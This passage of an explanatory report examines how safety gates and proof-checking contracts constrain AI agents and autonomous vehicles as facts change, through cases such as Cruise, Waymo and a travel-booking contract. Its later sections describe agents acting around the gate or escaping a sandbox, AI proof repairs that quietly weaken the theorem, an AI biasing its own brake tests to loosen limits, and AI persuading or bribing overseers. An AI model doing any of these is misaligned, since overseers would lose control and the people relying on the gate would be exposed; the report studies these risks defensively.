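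On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was designed to move the car out of traffic. The company changed the software so that its cars would remain stopped after a crash like this one.

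The car had detected that something was wrong, but its response caused further injuries, and doing nothing would have been better. A proof that the manoeuvre was safe would have had to assume that nobody was under the car. That assumption is true of almost every journey, so testers could easily overlook it, but it is much less reliable just after a collision. A fallback takes over when something unusual has happened, so its designers should not give it the assumptions that suit normal driving.

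On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many driverless cars operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, blocked traffic by stopping at junctions. Waymo reported that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes send staff a request to confirm a decision, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that the answers were delayed. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

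Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes one person a minute. Two people can handle the 100 requests an hour. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, there are 6,000 requests an hour, and the company needs 100 people.

Other drivers can usually go round one stopped car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block ambulances and fire engines. A proof about a single car would miss this danger, which comes from many cars stopping for the same reason. AI agents that run in many copies with the same model can fail in the same way. A change that makes the model wrong for one copy may trigger every copy's monitor at once, and the fallback then has to be safe for the whole group.

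How safe it is to stop also depends on the task. A DNA synthesiser can stop halfway through an order and waste only some chemicals. If the computer that runs the Maeslant barrier stopped during a storm surge while the doors were still open, Rotterdam would be exposed to the flood. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may leave some patients without a complete record in either place. For tasks like the last two, the designers need a fallback that can finish the job or reverse it, and they have to show that it will work after the main model has failed.

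## How do proof-checking gates for AI agents handle facts that change?

A monitor usually detects a departure from the model only after it happens. Designers of gates for AI agents can try to prevent some departures by tying each approval to recent facts. How well this works depends on what can change between reading a fact and acting on it.

Suppose an agent finds a hotel room for €180, and the family it works for allows €200 a night. The gate checks a proof that 180 is at most 200 and approves the booking. A second later, the hotel raises the price to €230. If the booking tool pays whatever the hotel charges, the family pays too much, even though the proof was valid and the price was current when the gate checked it.

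### Between the check and the action

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It has long affected operating systems, where an attacker can swap a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. One standard remedy is to make the check and the use a single uninterruptible step, as NASA's analysts suggested for the counter in Remote Agent.

Language models make the gap longer because the model has to read the result of one tool call and reason about it before making the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.7 seconds between two such calls in a simulated workplace chat. They also examined by hand the correct sequence of calls for 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed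 in the meantime. This count doesn't measure how often anything changes during the gap.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans lowered the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looks for risky pairs of tools caught 25 percent of the vulnerable cases in the correct sequences, but only 14 percent in the agent's own plans.
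- Joining two tools into one, so that the model doesn't have to think between them, cut the gap to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent. The 12 percent figure is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. A monitor that catches 14 percent of 55 plans would flag about eight of the 66 runs, or 12 percent, so these figures may count only the vulnerabilities the monitor detected. The shorter gap is a clearer improvement.

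The gap can also occur within a single step. A browser agent looks at a web page, chooses a button and clicks it. If the page changes before the click, the click may do something else. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies this case. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the problem is common across ten open-source browser agents and many real websites.

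### Checking again at the last moment

The most direct remedy is to repeat the check just before the action takes effect. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tests a gate that does this. When the gate approves an action, it issues a token

$$\tau=\mathrm{MAC}_k\big(a,\ \pi(z),\ n\big).$$

Here $a$ is the exact action, $z$ is the state of the permissions at the time, and $\pi$ picks out the parts of $z$ that matter, such as who gave the authority and under which version of the policy. The number $n$ can be used only once. MAC is a code that nobody can compute without the secret key $k$, so nobody can alter the token undetected. Just before the action takes effect, the gate applies $\pi$ to the current state. It blocks the action if the result has changed, if somebody has withdrawn the permission, or if $n$ has already been used.

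Shu took 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in AgentDojo and used a separate program to change the circumstances after approval. In 4,403 cases the approval was no longer valid. In the other 5,899, either nothing had changed or the change didn't affect the approval.

| What the gate compares at the last moment | Invalid actions it lets through |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it checks only at approval | 4,403 (100%) |
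| The action | 2,665 (61%) |
| The permissions | 1,719 (39%) |
| Both | 0 |

All four versions let through every valid action. The result in the top row was inevitable, since an early check cannot detect a later change. The other percentages depend on the mix of changes that the program generated, so they don't measure how often permissions change in real use.

Depending on the choice of $\pi$, the gate can refuse valid actions or let attacks through. An earlier version compared an internal identifier for each authorisation, so it refused valid actions when another component generated a new identifier for the same authorisation. The final version let through a quarter of the 2,560 attacks in CONTINUITY, an outside test suite that includes changes $\pi$ doesn't cover, such as changes in where data came from. The defence that shares the suite's name stopped them all. A fresh check helps only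 with facts that someone has included, much as the braking model couldn't account for a hill because it left out slope.

### One call through a proof-carrying contract

Comparing old and new values is not enough when safety depends on what might happen during or after the action. Ciliberto and colleagues address this by applying the idea of proof-carrying code to each tool call an agent makes. Their gate, the Airlock, carries out a call only if the agent proves that the agreed constraints will hold throughout the call in every case the model covers.

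In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three hotel nights and a visa. Three constraints apply at every moment:

- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- Only the consulate may receive the passport.
- Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from a language model with a prompt that both sides fixed beforehand. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee, and releases the fee once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa.

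The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has recorded the answer. The agent then turns to the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and tries to book it for the first night at up to €900. This call goes as follows:

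1. The agent submits the call and a proof, and identifies the view it relied on, which is a numbered snapshot of the records it may see.
2. The Airlock itself writes out the statement that the proof has to establish, as the host does in proof-carrying code.
3. A small checker goes through the proof, while the Airlock continues to look after the contract.
4. If the proof is valid and still in time, the Airlock reserves €900 in its ledger and then makes the booking, with €900 as the most the hotel can charge.
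5. The Airlock reads the state again, adds it to a log, and tells the agent that it has now committed €900.

Let $v$ be the view, and let $C(s)$ mean that the records $s$ satisfy all the constraints. The statement in the second step is then

$$\text{View}(s)=v\ \wedge\ C(s)\ \wedge\ s\to^{\le n}s'\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{the call is admissible from } s'$$

for all $s$ and $s'$ in which the contract is active. The arrow means that the records can change from $s$ to $s'$ while the agent prepares its request and the Airlock checks it. A call is admissible if the model allows at least one outcome and every outcome it allows satisfies $C$. The requirement of at least one outcome matters, because otherwise a call that the model doesn't describe at all would pass automatically. For the Aurora, the proof comes down to $0+900\le 2000$ and $8\ge 7$.

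### How long a proof stays usable

An agent may need several seconds to prepare a request, and the world keeps changing during that time. Meanwhile, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine, which waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract, depending on what it reads. The agent chooses a number $n$, and its proof must cover every state reachable within $n$ of these control steps. The Airlock rejects the proof after more than $n$ steps, or if the agent has made another call since the view.

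Suppose a tool buys a ticket at the current price of €480, and €500 is left in the budget. The model allows the price to rise by at most €2 during each control step. If $n$ is 10, the price can reach €500 and the agent can prove that the purchase stays within the budget. If $n$ is 11, the price can reach €502 and no such proof exists. An agent that needs more time has to find a cheaper ticket. (A full model would also allow for price changes during the purchase itself.)

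The price can therefore be slightly out of date without making the approval wrong. But the €2 limit is part of the model and can go stale too. If the seller installs software that changes prices by €50 at a time, the proof will still pass and the agent may overspend.

The number $n$ also counts steps rather than seconds. If the computer freezes for a minute during a step, the price may rise by more than the model allows. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest setting a limit on such pauses, or using a lease, a permission that lapses unless the Airlock keeps renewing it.

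### Seven assumptions

The guarantee rests on seven assumptions. In plain words, they are:

1. If the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true.
2. The models of the tools allow for everything that can happen to the records during a call, including changes that outsiders cause.
3. The control routine starts the contract only when the constraints hold, and keeps them true between the agent's calls.
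4. The Airlock runs as designed, so the call it carries out is the one whose proof it checked.
5. The records remain an accurate description of the world. This is fidelity.
6. If accurate records satisfy the constraints, the world is safe in the sense that the parties intended. This is adequacy.
7. The agent can affect the records and the world only through calls that the Airlock lets through. This is isolation.

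None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent, which is a strength of the design. But several depend on other people. For example, the seller's new software would violate the second assumption, even though neither the family nor the agency would have done anything wrong.

### A reported price and a current price

Fidelity and adequacy also have exact definitions. Let $w$ be the state of the world, and let $\rho(w,s)$ mean that the records $s$ are a valid description of it. Suppose that a call, or a step of the control routine, can change $w$ and $s$ into $w'$ and $s'$. Fidelity requires that

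$$\rho(w,s)\ \wedge\ (w,s)\to(w',s')\ \Longrightarrow\ \rho(w',s'),$$

so records that are accurate at the start stay accurate throughout. (They also have to be accurate when the contract begins.) Adequacy requires that

$$\rho(w,s)\ \wedge\ C(s)\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{Safe}(w).$$

Whether a record stays accurate depends on the meaning $\rho$ assigns to it. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Suppose its records contain a price of €50 from ten o'clock. The record will always be true if it means that a market-data service reported €50 at ten o'clock, but it may be false within a second if it means that the share costs €50 now.

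A designer can therefore make fidelity much easier by recording only past events. Adequacy then becomes the difficulty, because the 10:00 report does not determine what an order will cost at 10:05. To keep the agent within its budget, the contract also needs something that constrains future events, such as an order with a maximum price.

The payment ledger uses this method. For each payment instruction $j$, let $r_j$ be the amount that the Airlock has reserved, $u_j$ the limit that the payment provider has set, and $a_j$ the amount that merchants have charged. The ledger is accurate if

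$$a_j\le u_j\le r_j\quad\text{for every } j.$$

If the reservations add up to at most €2,000, so do the charges. This holds even if charges arrive after the contract has ended, because the Airlock reserves the money before it sends the instruction. If it recorded spending only when a receipt came in, the agent could commit the same money twice.

The method relies on the provider to enforce its limits. If the provider starts letting merchants exceed them by 10 percent, an instruction for €900 can cost €990. The ledger will then understate what the family may have to pay until somebody changes the Airlock's payment routine to reserve the higher amount.

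A hotel booking combines both kinds of claim. A confirmation that is valid until Friday can mean that the booking service issued it, which stays true, and that the hotel will hold the room until Friday, which depends on the hotel. A digital signature shows who sent the confirmation, but not whether the hotel will keep its promise. The gate also has to establish that Friday hasn't passed. An earlier clock reading isn't enough because it gives only a lower limit on the current time, and the gate needs an upper limit.

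The hotel ratings are frozen so that the agent can't keep asking the language model until it gets the answer it wants. If the Aurora gets worse after its rating, the record still accurately shows what the model answered, but it no longer protects the family from a bad hotel. The parties can agree in advance on what new evidence would justify another rating.

### When a provider changes its rules

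To save engineers from repeating much of this work for every contract, Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for services such as payments and bookings. Each module comes with proofs and a list of the conditions those proofs depend on.

A tree then connects each contract's guarantee to these conditions. One branch might lead from the €2,000 budget to the accuracy of the ledger, and then to the condition that the provider accepts instructions only from the Airlock. For a condition that nobody can prove, the tree records whether somebody has taken responsibility for it, whether tests or monitoring reduce the risk, or whether the parties have accepted it. If the provider changes its rules about who may use an account, engineers can follow the branches from that condition to every contract that needs review.

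This is a good way to decide what to review, but somebody still has to learn of the change. Cryptographers would not have learned from the tree that Apple had redesigned its prefetcher. The Airlock also checks the evidence for its assumptions only when a contract starts, so a provider could change its rules the next day without stopping the contract. The travel contract lasts at most 30 days, which limits the damage, but the modules could stay in use for years.

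Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems in Lean and published their code, but they leave practical evaluation to future work. They want that evaluation to measure whether contracts capture what people intend, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether the system does useful work at an acceptable cost. There is no evidence yet about how often a proof would arrive too late or a module's conditions would fail.

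### Permissions that expire

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) use "proof" differently, to mean a signed record that a program can check against a list of rules. A gateway allows or denies each action, and a recorder links the events so that any later alteration can be detected. Each contract has a start date, an end date and a log of revocations. An action at time $t$ is valid only if $t$ falls between the two dates and the log contains no revocation before $t$. If a manager withdraws a permission at 10:05, an action at 10:06 is invalid, but one at 10:03 remains valid.

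This rule applies to every action that has an effect, so a permission that was valid when the task began doesn't automatically cover the last step. A small gap remains because the recorder logs the action before it takes effect, and the permission could be revoked in between.

The rule covers permissions, but not the other facts an agent acts on. The system stores what the agent read, such as a share price from a website, so that an auditor can replay the task with the same price even if the live one has changed. The replay can show that the agent responded properly to the price it received, but not that the price was still current. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a system can't capture every time-sensitive fact, and their guarantee includes a probability that an action depended on something the record leaves out. Somebody has to estimate that probability, as with the error rate in Dalrymple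 and colleagues' guarantee.

### A solver that looks for contradictions

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent describes its action in a strict format and doesn't need to supply a valid proof. A program translates the description into a formula. The gate combines this formula with the current state and a fixed set of safety axioms, and blocks the action if a solver finds a contradiction.

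Suppose an axiom limits transfers to €10,000 a day, and the agent has already sent €8,000 that day. A further transfer of €3,000 would contradict the axiom. The agent can't get around the limit by splitting a large transfer into small ones, because the gate reads the running total each time. Wu and colleagues tested scenarios that they present as illustrations rather than a representative benchmark. In these scenarios, no attack succeeded and the gate blocked no legitimate action. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, which leaves little time for facts to change.

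But finding no contradiction is weaker than proving the action safe, because it shows only that the action obeys the axioms for at least one set of values. If the gate's designers forgot to supply the running total, the solver could set it to zero and approve the €3,000. The method is safe only if the formula specifies the value of every fact that matters, whereas the Airlock requires a proof for every state the agent can't rule out.

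The safety theorem also assumes that the state changes only through the actions the gate handles. If another employee sends €2,000 from the same account just after the solver approves a transfer, the two transfers together may exceed the limit.

### Certificates and policy engines

Gabbay's certificates put the facts into the certificate itself, as public data about the action. The translation from logic into equations works by making every true statement equal to zero. An equation $t=t'$ becomes $(t-t')^2$, and "and" becomes addition, because a sum of squares is zero only if each square is. Suppose the policy for an invoice is that the recipient $r$ must be the approved supplier $r_0$ and the payment $x$ must equal the amount due $y$. The agent has to prove that

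$$(r-r_0)^2+(x-y)^2=0.$$

If the supplier corrected the invoice an hour ago but the public data still contain the old $y$, the old payment satisfies this equation, so the proof is valid. The receiving system has to compare the data with its own current records. The certificate has no separate field for the time, so an operator who wants certificates to expire must put a time in the public data and a rule about it in the policy.

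A simpler kind of gate is already in commercial use. Amazon's policy engine for agents checks each tool call against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language. Ciliberto and colleagues cite Cedar as an example of combining proofs about a model with tests of whether the real program matches it. Since nobody has to search for a proof, the engine can decide immediately before the call. Its decision is still only as current as the data it receives. For example, if the engine reads a user's role from a login token, a user who loses that role may keep its permissions until the token expires.

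The rules also have to be simple enough for the engine to decide immediately. In the travel example, a limit of €600 a night would keep the trip within €2,000, but would refuse a first night at €900 followed by two at €500. Somebody could write a better rule that adds up the total, but they would have to devise one in advance for every constraint. With the Airlock, people write the constraint and the agent has to show that each call respects it.

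| Gate | What stays fixed | What it reads afresh | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu | The list of facts that matter | Permissions and policy version, just before the action | That the list is complete |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | Constraints and tool models, for the life of the contract | The records, after every call and control step | That the tool models cover what can happen and the records are accurate |
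| Rhodes and Kang | The contract and a snapshot of the policy | Dates and revocations, at each action | That the record includes every action and every input |
| Wu and colleagues | The safety axioms and the translation | The current state, at each check | That the translation is faithful and actions have no other effects |
| Gabbay | The policy and the approved settings | Public data about the action, if the receiver insists on current data | That the data are true |
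| A policy engine that uses Cedar | The rules, until somebody edits them | The call and the data that come with it | That the data are up to date |

### Actions that go around the gate

All these gates assume that the agent can act only through them. Suppose the travel agent spends €1,500 directly from the family's payment account. The purchase doesn't appear in the ledger, so the agent can still prove that the €900 booking keeps the total below €2,000.

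If the tool models allowed for such purchases during any call, every call might break the budget, so no proof would succeed and the Airlock would refuse everything. Designers therefore restrict the agent's access. Ciliberto and colleagues run the agent in a sandbox with no network connection, except perhaps to the company that runs its language model, and keep all passwords out of its reach. Rhodes and Kang give only one component the credentials to change anything.

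Isolation can also go stale when somebody discovers a flaw in the sandbox, and the agent may be the first to find it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them when they attacked Hugging Face. After an escape, the gate would still check the calls it receives, and its log would contain only valid proofs.

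## Can the model and specification be updated without losing the guarantee?

A verifier doesn't have to go stale if people can revise its model and specification when the world changes. But a revision can introduce mistakes, and anyone who can loosen the rules can get the verifier to approve actions it was meant to block, even if it still works correctly.

### Approval for a limited time

The simplest arrangement is to let every approval expire after a set period, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. A short period also makes the proof easier, because the proof has to cover fewer future steps.

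Their bound on model error gives a way to choose the period. With a chance of error of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the system stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To keep this at 99 percent or more, the period can be no longer than

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{0.01}{\varepsilon}.$$

| $\varepsilon$ | Steps allowed | A vehicle's gate that decides ten times a second | A DNA synthesiser's gate that checks ten orders a day |
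|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | About 10 | 1 second | 1 day |
| 0.0001 | About 100 | 10 seconds | 10 days |
| 0.00001 | About 1,000 | 100 seconds | 100 days |

Renewal does not by itself reduce the total risk. If each 100-step period is safe with probability 99 percent, the probability that ten such periods are all safe is about 90 percent, the same as for one period of 1,000 steps. Renewal helps when the operators find an error in the model during the new check, or when they have gathered evidence that $\varepsilon$ is lower than they thought.

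Such evidence can take a long time to collect. To be 95 percent confident that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.00001, the operators need about 300,000 steps without an error. The vehicle's gate completes that many in just over eight hours, but the synthesiser's gate would need 82 years. The operators also have to recognise an error when one occurs, which is easy for a missed stop but hard for a harmful sequence that nobody has used yet.

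$\varepsilon$ can also change over time. If it starts at 0.00001 and rises tenfold halfway through a period of 1,000 steps, the chance of a safe period drops from 99 to about 95 percent. Errors tend to cluster, as they do when brakes wear out, but this matters much less because the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step, however the errors are related. For 100 steps at 0.0001, that sum is 1 percent. The calculation fails when the operators use a value of $\varepsilon$ measured before the world changed.

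Where engineers know how fast something ages, they can base the period on that rate instead. The brakes in the running example fell from 5 to 3.5 m/s² in two years. At a steady rate, they would lose 0.5 m/s² in eight months, so a gate that assumes 4.5 m/s² is safe if a mechanic tests the brakes every six months. A repair can also weaken the brakes suddenly, for example if the mechanic fits the wrong pads, so any repair should end the approval early.

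### Hardware that stops when its permission runs out

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce such limits. In what they call "mortal AI", a program would carry an expiry date, and secure hardware with its own clock would not run it after that date. In another version, which they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a chip needs a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. If the tokens expire quickly, the regulator can shut the machines down by ending the supply. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to bacteria that scientists breed to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory.

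Unlike a monitor, an expiry date works even if nobody has noticed that the model is wrong, because it turns a possible wrong approval into a refusal. But an attacker who can slow the clock can extend the approval. A fault at the token issuer could also stop every machine at once, so each machine needs a safe way to stop. And if the regulator's computer sends out new tokens without rechecking the model, the approval effectively lasts forever.

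### What each kind of change requires

The guarantee requires evidence that the model covers what can happen in reality, and a proof that everything the model allows meets the specification. Updating the model or specification can invalidate the evidence or the proof, depending on whether the update allows more behavior or less.

| Update | Example | What carries over | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|---|
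| The model allows more | Assume at least 3 m/s² of braking instead of 5 | If the old model covered reality, so does the new one | The proof |
| The model allows less | Assume at least 5 m/s² instead of 3 | The proof | Evidence that the brakes are that good |
| The specification accepts less | Demand 2 m of clearance instead of 1 | If the old standard was adequate, so is the new one | The proof |
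| The specification accepts more | Demand 1 m instead of 2 | The proof | A decision that the lower standard is safe enough |

An operator could let an AI make the cautious changes in the first and third rows, since a proof checker can catch its mistakes, though the AI may still make the gate refuse too many actions. The checker gives no protection against the changes in the other two rows, because the old proof still passes after them.

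The first row is less useful when the old model has already failed. If the brakes no longer give 5 m/s², someone has to measure them, because a lower number picked without measurement may still be too high.

Updating the gate while the vehicle is moving can also break the guarantee. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 16 m when the gate receives the corrected braking figure of 3.5 m/s². Under the new model the vehicle needs 19.3 m to stop, so the gate has no safe speed left to approve. The proof for the new version covers only vehicles that start in a safe position under that version. The operators should install the update while the vehicle is parked, or prove that the vehicle can get from any position the old gate allowed to one the new gate allows. They also have to cancel any unused approvals from the old version.

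Engineers can sometimes prove that a change is safe before making it. The seL4 kernel keeps programs apart partly by giving each group fixed slices of time. According to *News* (2026) from Proofcraft, a company that works on the kernel's proofs, the security proofs used to require a single schedule for as long as the system ran. In June 2026 Proofcraft delivered a verified way to load new schedules while the system is running. A system can now use long slices during startup and shorter ones afterwards, and the security proofs cover both phases.

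### The falling cost of proving again

Re-verifying a system after a change used to take enough work to discourage updates. The seL4 kernel contains 8,700 lines of C, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the kernel's main proofs run to about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of code. When the developers added a feature called reply capabilities, re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year. The paper also cites a study in which proof length grew roughly with the square of statement length, so a specification twice as long would need about four times as much proof.

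Large changes to seL4 still take a long time. In June 2026 Proofcraft finished proving the correctness of a version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, such as those in cars. Proofcraft describes the work as years in the making, and the proof so far applies only to RISC-V processors.

AI has reduced the cost for other systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that two researchers used Claude to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. They spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions and also paid to rent several cloud machines. Most of their messages were short instructions, such as telling Claude to finish a particular proof. In the longer ones, they told Claude which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. The project proved different properties of a different kernel, so its cost isn't directly comparable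 with seL4's, but two people probably couldn't have done this at that price a few years earlier.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Lim et al., 2026) describes how OSS-Verify handles changes to code. When Claude finds a bug, it patches the library, a program generates a new specification from the patched code, and Claude proves that specification. The proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines. The project penalises patches and logs them for auditors, to discourage Claude from rewriting a library so that it trivially can't crash.

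Some broken proofs need only a small repair. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested whether proofs still work after somebody reorganises a program without changing what it does. In 139 of the cases where a proof broke, the researchers could try the same small repair, adding one name to one step of the proof, and it worked in 109. These cases suited the repair, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a more ambitious system that repairs faults in a compiler and then updates the proofs that the compiler is correct.

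### Repairs that change the theorem

An AI asked to repair a proof can make it pass by changing the statement being proved. Suppose an engineer lowers the braking figure to 3.5 m/s² and asks an AI to repair the proof that 10 m/s is safe. That statement is now false for a gap of 16 m, but the AI could make the proof pass by adding the premise that the gap is at least 20 m. If the gate's software doesn't check that premise, the vehicle is no safer than before.

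*CAPRI* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a similar outcome, in which the proof system accepts the project but the AI has changed more than the developer allowed. The paper's remedy is a repair contract, a file that lists the text the AI may and may not edit. A repair counts only if the proof checker accepts the proof and a separate program confirms that the AI stayed within the contract.

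The problem can also build up slowly. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project about a pair of water tanks, in which a researcher used ChatGPT to explore proof strategies. Each edit seemed acceptable at the time, but a later comparison with the original outline showed that definitions, assumptions and public claims had all changed, which the paper calls theory drift. A repair contract can protect the wording of a theorem, but when the task really has changed, a person has to judge whether the new wording is right and write a new contract.

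*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a premise that went stale because the program gained a feature. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. Its original proof did not cover data that can be changed after it is created. Such changes can make an older object point to a newer one, which the earlier design ruled out. While extending the proof, the team found the old premise still in the specification and removed it. Had it stayed, the theorem would have been valid but would not have applied to the cases the extension was for. The paper points out that reviewers can find such problems by reading the theorem and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof.

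### Checking that the new model fits

Once the proof is finished, someone still has to confirm that the new model describes the world. Suppose an update requires a day of brake tests and ten days of proof work. If AI cuts the proof work to an hour, the update still takes a little over a day, and faster proving can hardly shorten it further. ARIA, whose programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, likewise argues in its 2026 thesis that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. It is funding tools that search for hidden assumptions and borderline cases and show people where a particular choice came from.

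Ma and colleagues developed several checks for new specifications that would suit an updated gate. One checks that the specification rejects the program that contained the original bug. For the vehicle, the new gate should refuse 10 m/s with a gap of 16 m, because approving that action led to the crash. Another makes small changes to a correct program and counts how many altered versions the specification rejects. A third compares the model with the real software on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

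These checks are useful, but the last one is much easier for software than for a vehicle or a power grid. A computer can run a function 100,000 times overnight, but nobody can cause that many power cuts to test whether a grid behaves as the new model predicts. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that no formal guarantee can establish that a specification matches what people meant.

### World models that keep learning

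A gate could update the model with every observation instead of replacing it from time to time. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a Bayesian version, in which a learning system considers many theories of how the world works and gives each theory $\tau$ a prior probability $P(\tau)$. As data $D$ arrive, theories that predicted them well gain probability, and each theory's updated probability is written $P(\tau\mid D)$.

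Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how such a system could limit the risk of an action. Let $h_\tau$ be the probability that the action causes harm if theory $\tau$ is true. Nobody knows the true theory, $\tau^*$, so the gate looks for a theory that is both plausible and alarming. It picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest value of $P(\tau\mid D)\,h_\tau$. By that choice,

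$$P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}\ \ge\ P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}.$$

If the true theory is the most probable one, then $P(\tau^*\mid D)\ge P(\tilde\tau\mid D)$, so $h_{\tau^*}\le h_{\tilde\tau}$, which means the real risk is no higher than the risk under the theory the gate picked.

Take three theories about one action.

| Theory | Risk of harm | Probability with few data | Probability with more data |
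|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 90% | 99% |
| B | 2% | 9% | 0.99% |
| C | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

With little data, C has the largest product, so the gate must use a risk bound of 50 percent and will probably block the action. With more data, A has the largest product and the bound falls to 0.1 percent, so the gate becomes more permissive.

This bound depends on several assumptions:

- The true theory is on the list, with a prior probability above zero.
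- Every observation comes independently from the same unchanging source.
- There are enough data for the true theory to have become the most probable, although nobody can tell exactly when that happens.
- The system calculates the probabilities correctly, and its definition of harm is adequate.

The second assumption excludes a changing world. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result that doesn't need it. For any small $\delta$, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that

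$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\ \ge\ \delta\,P(\tau^*)$$

at every moment, however long the system runs. The true theory may lose ground to others, but it is unlikely ever to fall below this floor. The gate can then take the highest risk among all theories above the floor. If every theory started with a probability of at least 1 percent and $\delta$ is 5 percent, the floor is 0.05 percent. With more data, the gate in the example can ignore C but not B, so the bound is 2 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

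The weaker result still needs the true theory to be on the list, and in a changing world that theory has to describe how the world changes. Suppose a learner has only two theories. Under the first, the brakes are always good and pass 99 percent of tests. Under the second, they are always worn and pass half. Neither is true of brakes that start good and become worn. The learner initially assigns the theories equal probability. After 100 passes in a row, the brakes wear out and begin to fail every other test. The old data favour the first theory so heavily that the learner needs about 42 more tests before it assigns the second a higher probability.

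A third theory, in which good brakes can wear out, can fix this. If they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wearing out before each test, two failures in a row make worn brakes about five times as likely as good ones. But the learner can then never be completely sure the brakes are good, since they may have worn out since the last test. It also can't respond properly to a kind of change that none of its theories describes.

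Real systems have far too many theories to consider one by one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities, with an error that should shrink as the network gets larger or trains for longer. However, a network that overlooks one unlikely but dangerous theory will produce a bound that is too low. A guarantee that holds after unlimited computation also doesn't show how large the error is today.

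Bengio and others developed the idea further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system would have no goals of its own. It could act as a gate for other AI systems by blocking any action whose estimated risk of harm is too high. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build it. The paper is mostly a research plan, and Scientist AI would still need a theory that describes how the world is changing.

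### Who may change the rules, and on what evidence

An AI often does better when its gate becomes more permissive, so it should not control the evidence for changing the gate. Suppose the vehicle's AI decides when to test the brakes, and learns that tests on hills lead to higher speed limits. On a road that rises one metre in every ten, gravity adds about 1 m/s² to the deceleration, so brakes that give 3.5 m/s² appear to give 4.5. A gate updated with that figure would approve a speed of almost 10 m/s with a gap of 16 m, and the vehicle would crash again on a level road. This could happen even if every reading was accurate and the AI didn't intend to deceive anyone, because it only had to prefer tests that led to higher speed limits.

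Tegmark and Omohundro warn that an adversary can easily manufacture or manipulate evidence, for example by hacking a single camera. They propose comparing several sensors and signing the readings cryptographically. This would detect a faulty or hacked sensor, but it would miss the error from the test on the hill, because all the vehicle's sensors would give consistent readings there. To prevent that error, a mechanic has to choose the place and time of the test, or the AI has to report every test it made and the conditions of each.

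The AI may also influence the people who decide on updates. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they think it risky to give a small group too much power. Their meta-contracts could require a vote and require every new contract to obey local law. A larger group is harder to corrupt but slower, which matters if the gate must quickly block a new pathogen. A sensible compromise is to let a few people tighten the rules immediately but require a wider vote, after a delay, to loosen them. Even then, someone could shut down a hospital's systems by tightening the rules.

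Nobody can prove who ought to have a vote, and ARIA's thesis treats this as a question for the social sciences, which would study how the people affected by a system can deliberate about acceptable risks and later contest a decision. It also notes that a regulator who accepts somebody else's proof needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the actual system. After an update, that includes checking that the operator is running the version the proof describes.

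### How regulated industries manage revision

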